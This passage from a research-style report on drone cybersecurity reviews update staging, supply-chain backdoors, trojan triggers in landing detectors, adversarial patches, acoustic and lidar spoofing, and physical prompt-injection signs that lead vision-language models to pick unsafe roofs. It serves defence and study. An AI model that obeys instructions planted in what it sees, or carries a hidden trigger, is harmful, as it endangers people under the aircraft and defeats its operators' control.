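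The calculation assumes that the attacker's chance of success stays the same, but a flaw that reaches 500 aircraft is worth more effort to an attacker. If the extra effort raised the yearly chance to 1 in 100, the expected loss would be five aircraft a year, 5,000 times the figure for a single aircraft. However, parked aircraft can't crash, so if only 100 are flying when the attack begins, the worst immediate result is 100 crashes and 400 grounded aircraft.

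An operator can limit the worst case by releasing an update in stages, first to five aircraft, then to 50, then to all 500. Suppose each of the first two stages has an 80% chance of revealing a malicious update before the next begins. The expected number of affected aircraft is then:

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 500 = 32

If an operator updates a fleet of 500 aircraft all at once instead of in stages, a faulty update can affect all 500. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update without staging it. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. A small first stage would probably have revealed this accidental fault, but malicious code that stays inactive until a set date could pass every stage. Staging also delays urgent repairs, so an operator needs a faster schedule for flaws that attackers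 are already using.

When data fails a check, Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend returning to the last known good state, accepting no new flights and alerting a person. A drone on the ground can stay there. One in the air can use the map it loaded before departure to finish its route or land at a prepared site. But that map won't show new obstacles, such as a crane that arrived after it was made, so each item of data needs an expiry time.

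Returning to older software conflicts with the rule that blocks old versions. The developer can get around this by re-signing the old program under a new version number. Someone still has to work out when the tampering began, because the older version may contain it too.

### Whether standards neglect traffic service providers

SkyGrid, a Boeing company that sells traffic services, argues that aviation security standards concentrate on equipment inside the aircraft and neglect service providers. The main example in its white paper *Closing the Gap* is an attacker who alters navigation data on a provider's server and sends an aircraft off course. In *Addressing the Need for Comprehensive Cybersecurity in Advanced Air Mobility*, SkyGrid warns that one compromised provider could affect several aircraft at once. The company would benefit if customers came to see secure traffic services as a specialist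 product.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which tracks missing drone standards, independently supports part of this argument. In its 2020 roadmap, it found that airborne standards did not cover cloud-based providers that run around the clock, and that general cloud standards did not meet aviation's safety needs. In its last progress report, ANSI (2025) still listed no published standard that filled this gap, and the two unfinished projects under that heading are about monitoring vehicle health. Ghazanfari and colleagues add that FAA specifications define message formats for air taxi services but don't require proof of where data came from or how fresh it is. Their survey is weaker confirmation because it partly relies on SkyGrid.

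Current standards offer some guidance on these threats, contrary to SkyGrid's claim that they offer "no guidance". ANSI lists standards for dependable drone software, remote updates and aircraft cybersecurity, and parts of them could apply to providers. EUROCAE, a European standards body, also published security guidance in 2025 for vertical take-off aircraft and "collaborative systems".

SkyGrid's proposed solution favours two general security frameworks, ISO 27001 and one from NIST, the American standards agency. A test for the FAA, described in Unifly's *Unified UTM Cybersecurity Model* (2023), suggests that these are not enough. Unifly, which sells traffic management software, found that meeting ISO 27001 still left requirements specific to drone traffic unmet. The gap matters because a proposed FAA rule would accept ISO 27001 as one way to comply, according to Crowell & Moring's *Hacker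 No Fly Zone*.

The project planned 20 live flights under normal conditions, 20 with the original system under attack and 20 with a hardened version under attack. Hardening reduced the number of missing or incomplete protections from 26 to 11. But the testers still found 16 vulnerabilities, down from 18, including two serious ones, down from three. Unifly also has an interest in the results because it wants a certification scheme for products like its own, but it had little reason to exaggerate how many flaws remained in its product. The small drop in vulnerabilities suggests that procedures on paper can improve much faster than the software itself.

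### Parts, open-source code and trained models

A drone maker may buy the flight controller from one company, the battery from another and the camera software from a third. Shrestha and colleagues describe attacks during production, distribution and updates. An attacker can also take a genuine update apart, add code and reassemble it, so it is important to check the update's signature. Tampering before the supplier signs the software is much harder to find.

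Many drones use open-source autopilots such as PX4 and ArduPilot. Anyone can inspect the code, which helps both defenders and attackers. A public fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, often before every operator has installed it. Attackers can also exploit trust among volunteers. A contributor to xz, a widely used compression tool, spent about two years gaining the maintainer's trust before adding a backdoor. An engineer discovered it in 2024 after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual.

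A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, including those from other projects. Autonomy Global's *Inside the Drone Software Supply Chain* presents these lists as a way to expose hidden vulnerabilities. An operator with such a list can quickly find the affected aircraft when somebody reports a flaw in a component, but the list can't reveal unreported flaws.

Batteries and chargers also contain software. If a battery's chip reports 60% charge when only 20% remains, the dispatch software may approve a flight that the drone can't finish. The autopilot can guard against this by measuring the battery's voltage and current itself. A compromised charger could damage every battery at a depot, or start a fire by overcharging them. Chargers need a temperature cut-off that software cannot override.

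Tampering with a trained model is harder to detect, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody can read like program code. In 2017, researchers at New York University trained a road-sign classifier to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them, while classifying other images normally. A landing-site detector with a similar hidden trigger could pass any number of tests on ordinary photographs, because none of the photographs would contain the trigger.

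Ghazanfari and colleagues list two methods for finding such triggers. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model put every image in a chosen category. If one category needs an unusually small pattern, someone may have planted it. STRIP blends a camera image with several others. Blending usually changes the prediction for a normal image, but an image with a strong trigger tends to keep the same prediction. Neither method proves that a model has no trigger, so a buyer should also ask who trained the model and on what data, and should keep a simpler check that doesn't depend on the model, such as a minimum lidar distance.

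### Flaws found in real drones

In 2018 the security company Check Point showed that an attacker could use a malicious link in the online forum of DJI, the largest drone maker, to steal the login token of a user who clicked on it. The token also worked on DJI's other services, so the attacker could see the user's flight logs and photographs. If the user used DJI's fleet software, the attacker could also see live video and the drone's position. DJI repaired the flaw before Check Point published its findings, and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

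In 2023 Schiller and other German academics reported 16 flaws in DJI drones, some of which let an attacker run code on the aircraft. An attacker could trigger 14 of the 16 through the operator's phone and crash the drone in flight. DJI repaired the flaws.

Drones from other countries have weaknesses too. In *Securing UAS Fleets from Cyber Attacks*, Sugg, Habicht and colleagues (2024) studied models that could qualify for two American lists of trusted drones. Many came with insecure factory settings, such as default passwords. In an earlier demonstration, team members used such settings to make a drone return to its launch point against its operator's wishes. The team then built a small device that finds these settings, changes them and checks that the old ones no longer work. It worked on three commercial drones at a New York test site in July 2024.

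Sugg and colleagues found that drones on an approved list, or eligible for one, can still have insecure settings. They excluded Chinese drones, so their results can't show which country's products are safer.

### Hidden access in Chinese-made drones

American officials worry that a Chinese manufacturer could send drone data to the Chinese government or disable its drones in a crisis. In 2024 guidance, CISA and the FBI cited China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The law is evidence that the government could demand access, but doesn't show that it has done so.

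The technical evidence is mixed. In 2020 the security firms Synacktiv and GRIMM found that one of DJI's Android apps could download and install software without using Google's app store. DJI said the feature helped keep safety functions up to date. That year, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested three DJI models for an American drone company and found no evidence that the drones sent data to DJI, China or any other unexpected destination.

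Both findings can be true, because a test covers only the software installed that day, and a maker that can update a drone remotely can change what it does later. A government that can order the company to use its normal update system may not need a backdoor. Buyers therefore have to judge who could put pressure on the maker as well as what its current software does. An operator can lower the risk by keeping drones offline and reviewing each update before installing it, but this delays security fixes.

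American restrictions have expanded from government purchases to the wider market. Federal agencies generally cannot buy drones from listed Chinese companies. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission added drones and critical components made in any foreign country to its Covered List, which blocks the approvals that new radio equipment needs before sale. The components included flight controllers, batteries and motors. People could still buy and fly models that already had approval. In January 2026 the commission exempted drones on the Pentagon's approved list and products with enough American content, initially until January 2027.

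These rules reduce the number of companies that a foreign government can pressure. They do little about default passwords, and they may keep older Chinese drones in service for years because replacements cost more.

### Faster discovery and slow approval

AI now finds software flaws faster than developers can repair many of them. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the competing AI systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11. AI systems have improved greatly since then, for attackers as well as defenders.

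Installing repairs is often slower than writing them, particularly in aviation. A change to approved flight software normally requires new tests and an analysis of everything the change might affect. A major change also needs the regulator's approval. Suppose AI tools report ten relevant flaws a month in an aircraft's software, and the maker can get four repairs a month approved. After a year, 72 flaws are still waiting. Combining repairs into two releases a year would reduce the paperwork, but a flaw would wait three months on average before the approval process began. Attackers can use the same tools to find the flaws in the meantime.

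Skipping the approval process would be dangerous because a faulty fix could affect every aircraft that installs it. It is better to separate the software that needs frequent changes from the software that keeps the aircraft in the air. Engineers can then update the internet-facing parts quickly, while a small flight-control program accepts only a few strictly limited messages. A flaw in the flight software matters less if an attacker cannot reach it. The operator can also respond without changing approved code, for example by switching off a connection or grounding the fleet.

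Regulators could create a faster route for security repairs that leave flight behaviour unchanged, and accept automated tests as part of the evidence. Using AI tools is cheapest before the first approval, because repairs then don't require reopening a finished certification. Developers of most pilotless air taxis can still do this, but it is too late for avionics already in service.

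## Deceiving cameras, lidar and trained detectors

An attacker can also change what an aircraft's sensors receive without altering its software. This may achieve little on a fixed route like London's, but it matters for a drone that lowers parcels into unfamiliar gardens, follows a person, or has to detect a helicopter that isn't broadcasting its position.

### From pixels to a list of objects

A camera image reaches the software as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A trained detector passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger shapes such as wheels or rotor blades. A widely used detector such as YOLOv3 then predicts boxes at thousands of places in the image. For each box, it gives a position and size, a score from 0 to 1 for whether the box contains an object, and a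 score for each type of object.

The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, such as 0.5, and removes duplicates around the same object. The remaining boxes form the list. During training, an algorithm adjusts millions of weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from labels people supplied.

The flight planner may receive only the final list of detected objects. If the threshold for inclusion is 0.5, a car that scores 0.49 is left off, so an attacker can hide a car just by pushing its score below the threshold.

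### What makes an example adversarial

Let x be an image, y the correct answer, f the model and L the loss. An adversarial example is the image x + δ, where δ is the change that does the most damage within a set limit:

δ = the change that maximises L(f(x + δ), y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The bound ε keeps each pixel value close to the original, so a person may not notice the change. The attacker uses the same calculus as training, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss, rather than changing the weights to reduce it.

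Tiny changes to an image can add up because there are so many of them. A colour image of 416 by 416 pixels contains 519,168 numbers. If a score were a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight 0.001 in size, moving each number by 0.004 (about one brightness step in 256) in the harmful direction would shift the score by about 2.1. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by 0.003. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave roughly like weighted sums when the changes are small.

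Outsiders cannot adjust every pixel in a drone's camera. A physical attack therefore limits the area instead: the attacker may choose any printable colours inside a patch but cannot touch the rest of the scene. The attacker doesn't control the camera either, so the usual method maximises the average loss over many viewing conditions t:

p = the pattern that maximises the average over t of L(f(A(x, p, t)), y)

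Here A pastes the pattern p into the image at the scale, rotation and brightness that t specifies. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

### Weather, patterns, sensor attacks and planted triggers

Four different causes can produce the same wrong list, and they call for different tests.

| Cause | What changes | What an attacker needs | Do tests on ordinary images reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
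| Bad weather or glare | The whole scene | No attacker involved | Yes, if the images include such weather |
| Adversarial pattern | A surface in the scene | A printer, and the model or a similar one | No |
| Attack on the sensor | The measurement itself | A laser, mirror or sound source that reaches the sensor | No |
| Planted trigger | The model's weights | Influence over training or the supplier | No, unless the images contain the trigger |

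Detectors can make large errors even when nobody is attacking them. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, trained YOLOv3 to find cars from above. Its mean average precision, a score lowered by missed cars and false detections, was 56.2% on clear images of a street. Simulated fog, rain, snow and changes in lighting and colour cut this to 34.2%.

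The best flight evidence for adversarial patterns involves an umbrella. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, attacked drones that follow a person at a set distance. These drones typically judge distance from the box around their target:

box height = focal length × person's height / distance

The printed umbrella made the tracker lock on to a small part of its pattern, which shrank the tracker's bounding box. If the box shrinks to half its height, the drone flies towards the person, because it must halve its distance to restore the box to its original size.

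The team flew three commercial models ten times each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres, close enough for a net gun, in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but it never crashed. The other two models, which are lighter and normally follow at about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. With only ten flights per model, a measured rate of 60% could reflect a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Only one of the team's umbrella patterns worked on the commercial drones, whose software the team had not seen. The 100% success rate elsewhere in the paper comes from tests in which a person carried the drone.

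Sound can make a drone follow the wrong person. Many camera drones hold the camera steady with a gimbal, a motorised mount that relies on a gyroscope. The gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating mass, and sound near its natural frequency shakes it. The electronics take samples too slowly to record this vibration faithfully, so the samples trace a slow rotation that isn't happening:

apparent frequency = sound frequency − n × sampling rate

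Here n is the whole number that brings the result closest to zero. The gimbal turns to cancel the false rotation, which swings the camera, and the tracker may then pick up a different person.

*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a commercial drone hovering at about 5 metres. The drone's built-in tracker switched to the wrong person in six of ten trials, and either switched or lost its target in eight. The paper's headline success rate of 95.5% also includes 100 bench trials. Wind alone rarely had the same effect. In simulated gusts, three of five trackers never switched targets, although one of those three lost its target in 75% of runs.

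In the flight tests, the sound came from a device attached to the gimbal. Someone with enough access to attach it could sabotage the drone more simply, though less discreetly. A separate loudspeaker worked about as well in bench tests on a stationary drone, but the team did not test one in flight.

False laser pulses can mislead lidar in a similar way. A false pulse that arrives 10 nanoseconds before the real one makes a surface appear 1.5 metres too close. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports position errors of more than 4.2 metres on real ground vehicles, with three popular methods that estimate position by comparing lidar readings with a map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made such attacks work in cities and other places with many distinctive features, where earlier versions often failed. These attacks make lidar matching a less dependable backup for satellite navigation. *Neural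 Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) describes a cruder attack that floods the sensor with pulses until the scan is nearly random noise.

Much of this lidar research concerns road vehicles. Keeping a laser aimed at a small aircraft in flight would probably be harder, except when the aircraft is hovering over a known landing pad.

Ahmari, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) tested planted triggers in *An Experimental Study of Trojan Vulnerabilities in UAV Autonomous Landing*. They flew an aircraft over landing pads and extracted more than 5,000 images from the video. They added a small chessboard pattern as the trigger to 30% of the training images and gave those images false labels. The resulting model classified 96.4% of clean images correctly but only 73.3% of images with the trigger. The test used recorded images, and no aircraft tried to land under attack.

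The trigger was also rather unreliable, since the model still gave the right answer nearly three quarters of the time. Since 60% of the images were used for training, the attacker would have had to alter roughly 900 of them. A buyer who looked through the training data would have a good chance of noticing the changes, but couldn't make this check if the supplier delivered only the finished model.

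### What a false detection does to a flight

When software uses a detector to choose where to land, an error in the detected position shifts the landing point. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) describes a simulated air taxi that uses the centre of the detected box as the end point of its flight path. If a camera has a 60-degree field of view and produces images 416 pixels wide, each pixel covers 25 centimetres of ground from 90 metres up, so a box that is 20 pixels off moves the landing point by 5 metres. From 10 metres up, the same error moves it by about 55 centimetres.

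Repeating the detection during descent corrects many ordinary errors, but it would not correct for a convincing false pad printed 5 metres from the real one, because that pad stays in the same place throughout. A planted trigger could make the model reject a safe site, in which case the drone uses up battery finding another. It could also make the model accept a road as a garden, in which case somebody may get hurt. An overall accuracy figure such as 73.3% does not distinguish between these two failures.

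In obstacle avoidance, the dangerous error is failing to detect an object. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, traces how false lidar returns can keep an obstacle off the vehicle's object list, causing a planning error and then a collision. The attack depends on the software giving lidar more weight than its other sensors. A false obstacle makes the vehicle brake or swerve, which can be dangerous for an aircraft close to a building.

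Printed patterns are probably a minor threat to collision avoidance between aircraft. A delivery drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour and a helicopter flying towards it at 180 approach each other at about 67 metres a second. To have ten seconds of warning, the drone must detect the helicopter from about 670 metres away, and a pattern on the helicopter would have to work at that distance. The drone comes much closer to a pattern placed at a landing site.

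Tracking attacks leave a remote supervisor little time to react. In one umbrella test, the DJI drone was moving forward at 5 metres a second and descending at 2.5, fast enough to cover 12 metres in just over two seconds. Parcel drones and air taxis don't normally follow people, so these results mainly concern drones used for filming, policing and surveillance. Xie and colleagues point out that someone being stalked by a drone might use the same umbrella in self-defence.

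### Whether printed patterns work outdoors

Sceptics argue that printed patterns fool detectors in edited images but fail outdoors, where distance, angle and light keep changing. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. Its 2-metre decal for vehicle roofs uses only colours that the researchers' own printer could reproduce. If each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, the decal is about 36 pixels wide, and the camera blurs away any finer detail.

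The team tested the decal in simulation on a model that labels every pixel of an image. With the camera pointing almost straight down, the decal succeeded against 69% of the vehicles that the model could otherwise find from a height of 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, its success rate fell from 29% at viewing angles within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Against four detectors that draw boxes around objects, the decal never beat a control marking of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points.

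The team also printed the decal, put it on two model cars and took 21 pairs of photographs at scaled distances within the simulated range. None of the attacks worked, but at 95% confidence, 21 failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 13.3% (1 − 0.05^(1/21)). The comparable rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the photographs can't show whether printing weakened the attack.

An attacker can optimise the pattern across changing conditions, as Woo and Lee did by varying scale, rotation, brightness and contrast. They then put printed sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres. The detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level. Whether such a drop hides the car depends on the detector's threshold. With a normal score of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the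 detector would still report the car after a fall to 75% but miss it after a fall to 20%.

Woo and Lee knew the detector's exact weights, which a real attacker might not. They also compared the patterned sheets with bare cars, so the comparison doesn't show how much effect a plain sheet would have had. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut precision from 56.2% to 20.0%, and the optimised one cut it further to 6.0%, which suggests that most of the drop came from covering the roof with something unfamiliar.

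Optimising a pattern across many conditions also makes it less effective. When Woo and Lee added simulated weather to the process, the roof pattern reduced confidence by 54% instead of 73%, because it had to work in fog, snow and sunshine. Shrestha's team found something similar in simulation. Their decal removed only 3% of the vehicle pixels outside its own area when it had to work on every vehicle, while printable decals fitted to one image at a time removed 26%.

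A landing pad could be closer to the one-image case, since drones may approach it from the same direction every time and an attacker can study the scene for weeks. The sceptics seem right about distant and slanted views, but the umbrella flights are strong evidence against them at close range, because the drones were moving, the umbrella was real and the attackers had no access to the commercial software.

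### Defences against attackers who know them

Developers can train a model on attacked images as well as ordinary ones. Adversarial training chooses weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst allowed change:

minimise over θ the average of [max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y)]

If finding each δ takes ten extra passes through the model, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Sharifi and colleagues consider this prohibitive for small drones, but developers can do the training on the ground, and the trained model runs no slower than an ordinary one of the same size. The larger problem is that the training may not protect against attacks it didn't include. Xie and colleagues knew of no adversarial training method for the kind of tracker they attacked.

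Other defences try to find the patch and remove it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences using 94,000 attacked images. Without a defence, average precision for detecting people was 30.7 out of 100. The best method, NutNet, raised it to 76.5. It took 71 milliseconds per image, in which time a drone at 60 kilometres an hour flies 1.2 metres. Another method, PAD, scored almost the same but took about 30 seconds per image, in which time the drone would fly 500 metres. Training on the new images improved existing defences by an average of 15 points. Attacks adapted to a particular defence could still bypass many of the methods, though defences with complex or random elements resisted these attacks better.

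Simple filters such as blurring and JPEG compression need little computation, but Xie and colleagues regard them as ineffective against patterns that attackers have optimised to withstand such changes.

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee for any patch up to a stated size. One method, by Levine and Feizi, classifies many narrow vertical bands of an image separately and counts their votes. A patch can change only the votes of bands that it touches:

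bands affected ≤ patch width + band width − 1

With bands 20 pixels wide and a patch 36 pixels wide, the patch can affect at most 55 bands. Each affected vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, so the patch cannot change the answer if the winner leads by more than 110 votes. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. But when a drone descends to half its height, the same patch appears 72 pixels wide, and the lead must exceed 182 votes. The method also classifies only whole images. Zheng and colleagues note that certified defences for detectors need strict assumptions about the size and number of patches, and Xie and colleagues knew of none for their kind of tracker.

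Comparing sensors helps when an attack affects only one of them. Nagata and colleagues compare the position from lidar with an estimate from motion sensors, and report that this detects their own attack and limits the resulting drift. The check needs no new hardware, but its accuracy depends on the drone's motion sensors. Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest adding a code to lidar pulses so that the receiver can reject false ones, but this wouldn't stop an attack that uses a mirror to redirect the sensor's own pulses.

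*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors to hide real objects from a vehicle's lidar and to create false ones. It also notes that sensors often disagree for harmless reasons, such as a camera failing in low light. A vehicle that treats every mismatch as an attack will stop constantly, but ignoring mismatches could let attacks go undetected. This is another reason to keep a simple check that doesn't depend on the detector.

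Some defences check whether a tracked box moves consistently over time, because an attack may make its position or size jump suddenly. Xie and colleagues tested PercepGuard, which examines the last ten boxes and raises an alarm if they don't move like a pedestrian. It caught 60.7% of the original umbrella attacks, but only 2.8% after the team redesigned the pattern to produce plausible movement. A second system, VOGUES, also compares the tracker with a separate detector and checks the person's posture. It caught 88.8% of the original attacks and 52.4% of the redesigned ones, but an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time. The redesign reduced the attack's strength by at most about ten percentage points.

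In simulated sound attacks, trackers that used the target's appearance or compensated for camera movement did no better than simpler ones. They often switched to the wrong person more readily, because they kept following the false target where a simpler tracker would have lost it. Doubling the camera's frame rate from 30 to 60 images a second reduced the attack's success but required more processing.

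A drone choosing a landing site can also move and look again. In the decal simulations, the attack's success rate fell from 29% when the camera was almost directly overhead to 7% when it was 30 to 40 degrees off vertical. At a height of 20 metres, reaching that angle means flying about 14 metres sideways. An attacker who expected this manoeuvre could optimise the pattern for slanted views as well, but it would probably work less well from each angle.

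## Written instructions that mislead language models on drones

A trained detector detects only the kinds of object that people labelled for it. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text, so a drone that uses one can respond to scenes and requests that its developers never listed.

Researchers are interested in these models largely because of emergencies. Many recovery methods assume that someone has already chosen a safe place to land, but that place may have since filled with people. Software that only looks for flat ground can mistake water for a landing site. Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Drones that Think on their Feet*, argue that hand-written rules cannot cover every alarm over a city. *LLM-Land* (2025) turns camera images into captions, which a language model uses to identify obstacles and predict how they might behave.

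The models can also take tasks in ordinary language. With a drone tracking system called CloudTrack, someone could ask a drone to find a red Ford Mustang without first training a detector for that car. A detector finds all the cars, and a vision-language model then checks which one fits the description.

It is unclear whether any commercial service uses such a model in flight. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) write in *CHAI* that several commercial controllers allow it, but the work they cite connected ChatGPT to the PX4 autopilot and a simulator. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* that the need for fast responses currently limits the use of these models in safety-critical control of cars. An operator with a short fixed route like London's has little reason to add such a model.

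### From an answer to a flight command

In Ortiz's design, the model never controls the motors. An emergency landing takes five steps:

1. A neural network estimates the distance to each point in a downward camera image, and ordinary software marks the large flat areas.
2. The software cuts out up to five of these areas, and the model ranks the pictures by how safe they look.
3. The software takes the centre of the winning picture and uses lidar to work out where that point is in the real world.
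4. A conventional controller flies the drone there, and the model checks a close-up view for new dangers.
5. If the site still looks safe and the drone is low enough, a conventional landing controller takes over.

The third step relies on the geometry of a simple camera:

distance from the image centre in pixels = focal length × sideways distance / height

The model only chooses between pictures, but its choice determines where the drone lands. If the camera's focal length is 360 pixels and the drone is 40 metres up, a site 100 pixels from the centre of the image is about 11 metres to the side.

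Ortiz and colleagues rejected letting the model decide directly from raw images because a wrong, inconsistent or late answer could cause a crash. They tested their design in a simulated city, using three sizes of GPT-5 to represent models running on the drone, at a ground station and in the cloud. A cloud model would be the most capable, but jamming the drone's data connection would cut it off, possibly during an emergency it was meant to handle.

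The design also assumes that the camera and lidar are trustworthy during landing. A misleading sign on a roof can defeat the design even when they are, because the camera correctly records the sign's text.

### Readable text as an attack

Prompt injection means placing instructions in the data an AI model reads, so that it follows them in place of its user's. For a drone, that data includes any text the camera can see. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack*, attribute the weakness to the difficulty of separating trusted instructions from untrusted content. A typical model converts the image and the operator's request into lists of numbers called tokens and joins them:

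input = [image tokens; text tokens]

The model then predicts each word of its answer from the whole sequence. Training can make it give more weight to the operator's words than to words on a sign, but the model's structure does not guarantee this.

Unlike an adversarial pattern, which usually means nothing to a person, a misleading sign is readable and exploits the model's ability to follow language. Burbano and colleagues also tried an ordinary adversarial pattern against a model choosing between two roofs to land on. A pattern covering 5.5% of the image, enough to hide most of the landing area, raised the rate of wrong choices from zero to 10%. Even a pattern covering 64% of the image raised it to only 40%.

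Yang's own attack combines the two methods. It alters an image almost invisibly to redirect the model to a different task, and it succeeded 66% of the time against models whose internals the attackers could not see. But the attacker has to supply the altered image file, so someone standing on a roof could not carry out this attack.

### The CHAI experiments

CHAI assumes an attacker who can display text where the drone's camera will see it, for example on a roof the attacker owns, but cannot touch or hack the drone. The attacker knows the drone's task and the standing instructions its developers gave the model, but not the model's weights or the drone's exact view. The attacker can also test signs on the same model beforehand. Knowing the standing instructions is a strong assumption, though Burbano and colleagues note that such instructions sometimes leak or appear in product documentation.

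The researchers used software to search for wording and colours that worked across a set of images. They then tested the resulting signs on new images. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof to land on (simulated) | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
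| Finding a police car from the air (simulated) | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving (edited street photographs) | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small real vehicle, sign nearby | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

The best landing result, 72.8%, came from the images used in the search, so switching to new images made almost no difference for GPT-4o. For aerial tracking, the paper's introduction gives a best rate of 95.5%, but its detailed results give 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL2.5 on the search images. InternVL2.5 was unreliable even without an attacker. In the driving test, a third of its answers matched the attacker's goal without the sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

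The researchers also simulated a complete landing, with a clear roof beside one covered in debris. The drone always chose the clear roof until they put a sign on the other, after which it chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. Every run used the same flight path over the same two roofs, so the result may not apply to other places.

The physical tests used a small robotic car with a second robot blocking its path, and no real drone flew in any of the tests. The team printed the signs, photographed them with the car's camera in different positions and lighting, and checked whether the model would command the car to move forward. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because the sign suggested it was safe. A supervisor who saw only the final command would have missed that warning.

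A plain sign often fails to mislead the model. In two of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go, but changing the colours of one sign made it go. In the landing test against GPT-4o, wording from the search succeeded 72.8% of the time in optimised colours but only 25.5% in plain colours such as black and white. Poorly chosen words in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time. Tracking was easier to attack, and signs in plain colours succeeded 86.5% of the time against GPT-4o.

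An attacker who knows exactly what the drone will see can succeed more often. Signs that were each made for a single landing image succeeded on 84.4% of those images, but on only 48.4% of new ones.

GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 both date from 2024, and newer models are much more capable. Newer models might be easier to mislead because they read text better, or harder to mislead because they have better judgement, so the CHAI rates are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

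### How large a sign must be

Ling and colleagues studied an attacker who knows neither the user's question nor how the deployed system responds to test signs. They tested ten models from the GPT-4, Gemini 1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2 families. In simulated streets and buildings, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in most tests. This measure is lenient because any answer containing the attacker's chosen word counts as a success, and a word such as "stop" can appear in an ordinary navigation answer.

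The attack worked much less often when the text looked small or was viewed at an angle. In the simulated city, it succeeded against GPT-4o 84% of the time when the object carrying the text filled 5% of the image, but only 8% of the time at 3%. With a real ground vehicle, its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five metres, and from 93% for a sign viewed head-on to 12% at 60 degrees.

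These limits matter for a drone at cruising height. From 90 metres up, a square image with a 60-degree field of view covers about 10,800 square metres, so a sign would have to be about 23 metres on each side to fill 5% of it. From 10 metres up, the sign would need to be only 2.6 metres on each side. The danger is therefore greatest near the ground, or when software enlarges part of the image. Ortiz's design involves both, since it gives the model cropped pictures of possible landing sites and then a close-up of the chosen one.

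Attack success rates measured in simulation may also be too high. In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with misleading text in scenes photographed through smart glasses. Their highest attack success rate was 96% in simulation and 60% in the real world. Some of the signs used a language the wearer could not read, so a person nearby might not notice anything wrong.

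A 2026 review, also titled *SoK* like the earlier one on vehicle sensors, covers 96 papers on robots built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems. It finds that most security tests use simulations, stored data or a few types of robot. It also describes attacks like CHAI as limited in practice, because the attacker must place a visible sign where the camera will see it from a suitable angle.

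### When a drone should obey a sign

A drone that ignored all text would be safe from false signs, but it might land on a pad marked "closed". It should obey that sign if it is true, and ignore a "safe to land" sign on a roof full of people. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) call this difficulty trust boundary confusion in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* Warnings that should override the user and false instructions reach the drone through the same camera, and the image does not show who wrote them.

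Chang and colleagues tested seven models, mostly on image editing and planning tasks for a household robot. They added text that was either helpful, such as a notice that a microwave was out of use, or misleading. In one comparison without a defence, GPT-4o followed helpful text in 65% of cases and misleading text in 8%. GPT-5 never followed the misleading text, but it followed the helpful text in only 3.7% of cases. It could read the text well enough, and it resisted mainly by leaving the text out of its plans. A drone that behaved this way would resist the false roof sign but might also miss the true "closed" one.

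GPT-4o's 8% and the rate of over 70% in CHAI's landing test come from different tasks. In Chang's test, the misleading text contradicted a definite order from the user, such as to change someone's hair colour in a picture. CHAI's drone had to decide for itself which roof was safe, and the sign offered an answer. Burbano and colleagues had also optimised their signs, while Chang's basic test used plain text in a corner of the image. More forceful wording raised GPT-4o's average for misleading image edits from 8% to 29%. An emergency landing is more like CHAI's task than Chang's, so the 8% figure offers little reassurance.

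Chang's defence divides the work into three calls to a model:

- **Observe:** list all the text and symbols in the image, without acting on them.
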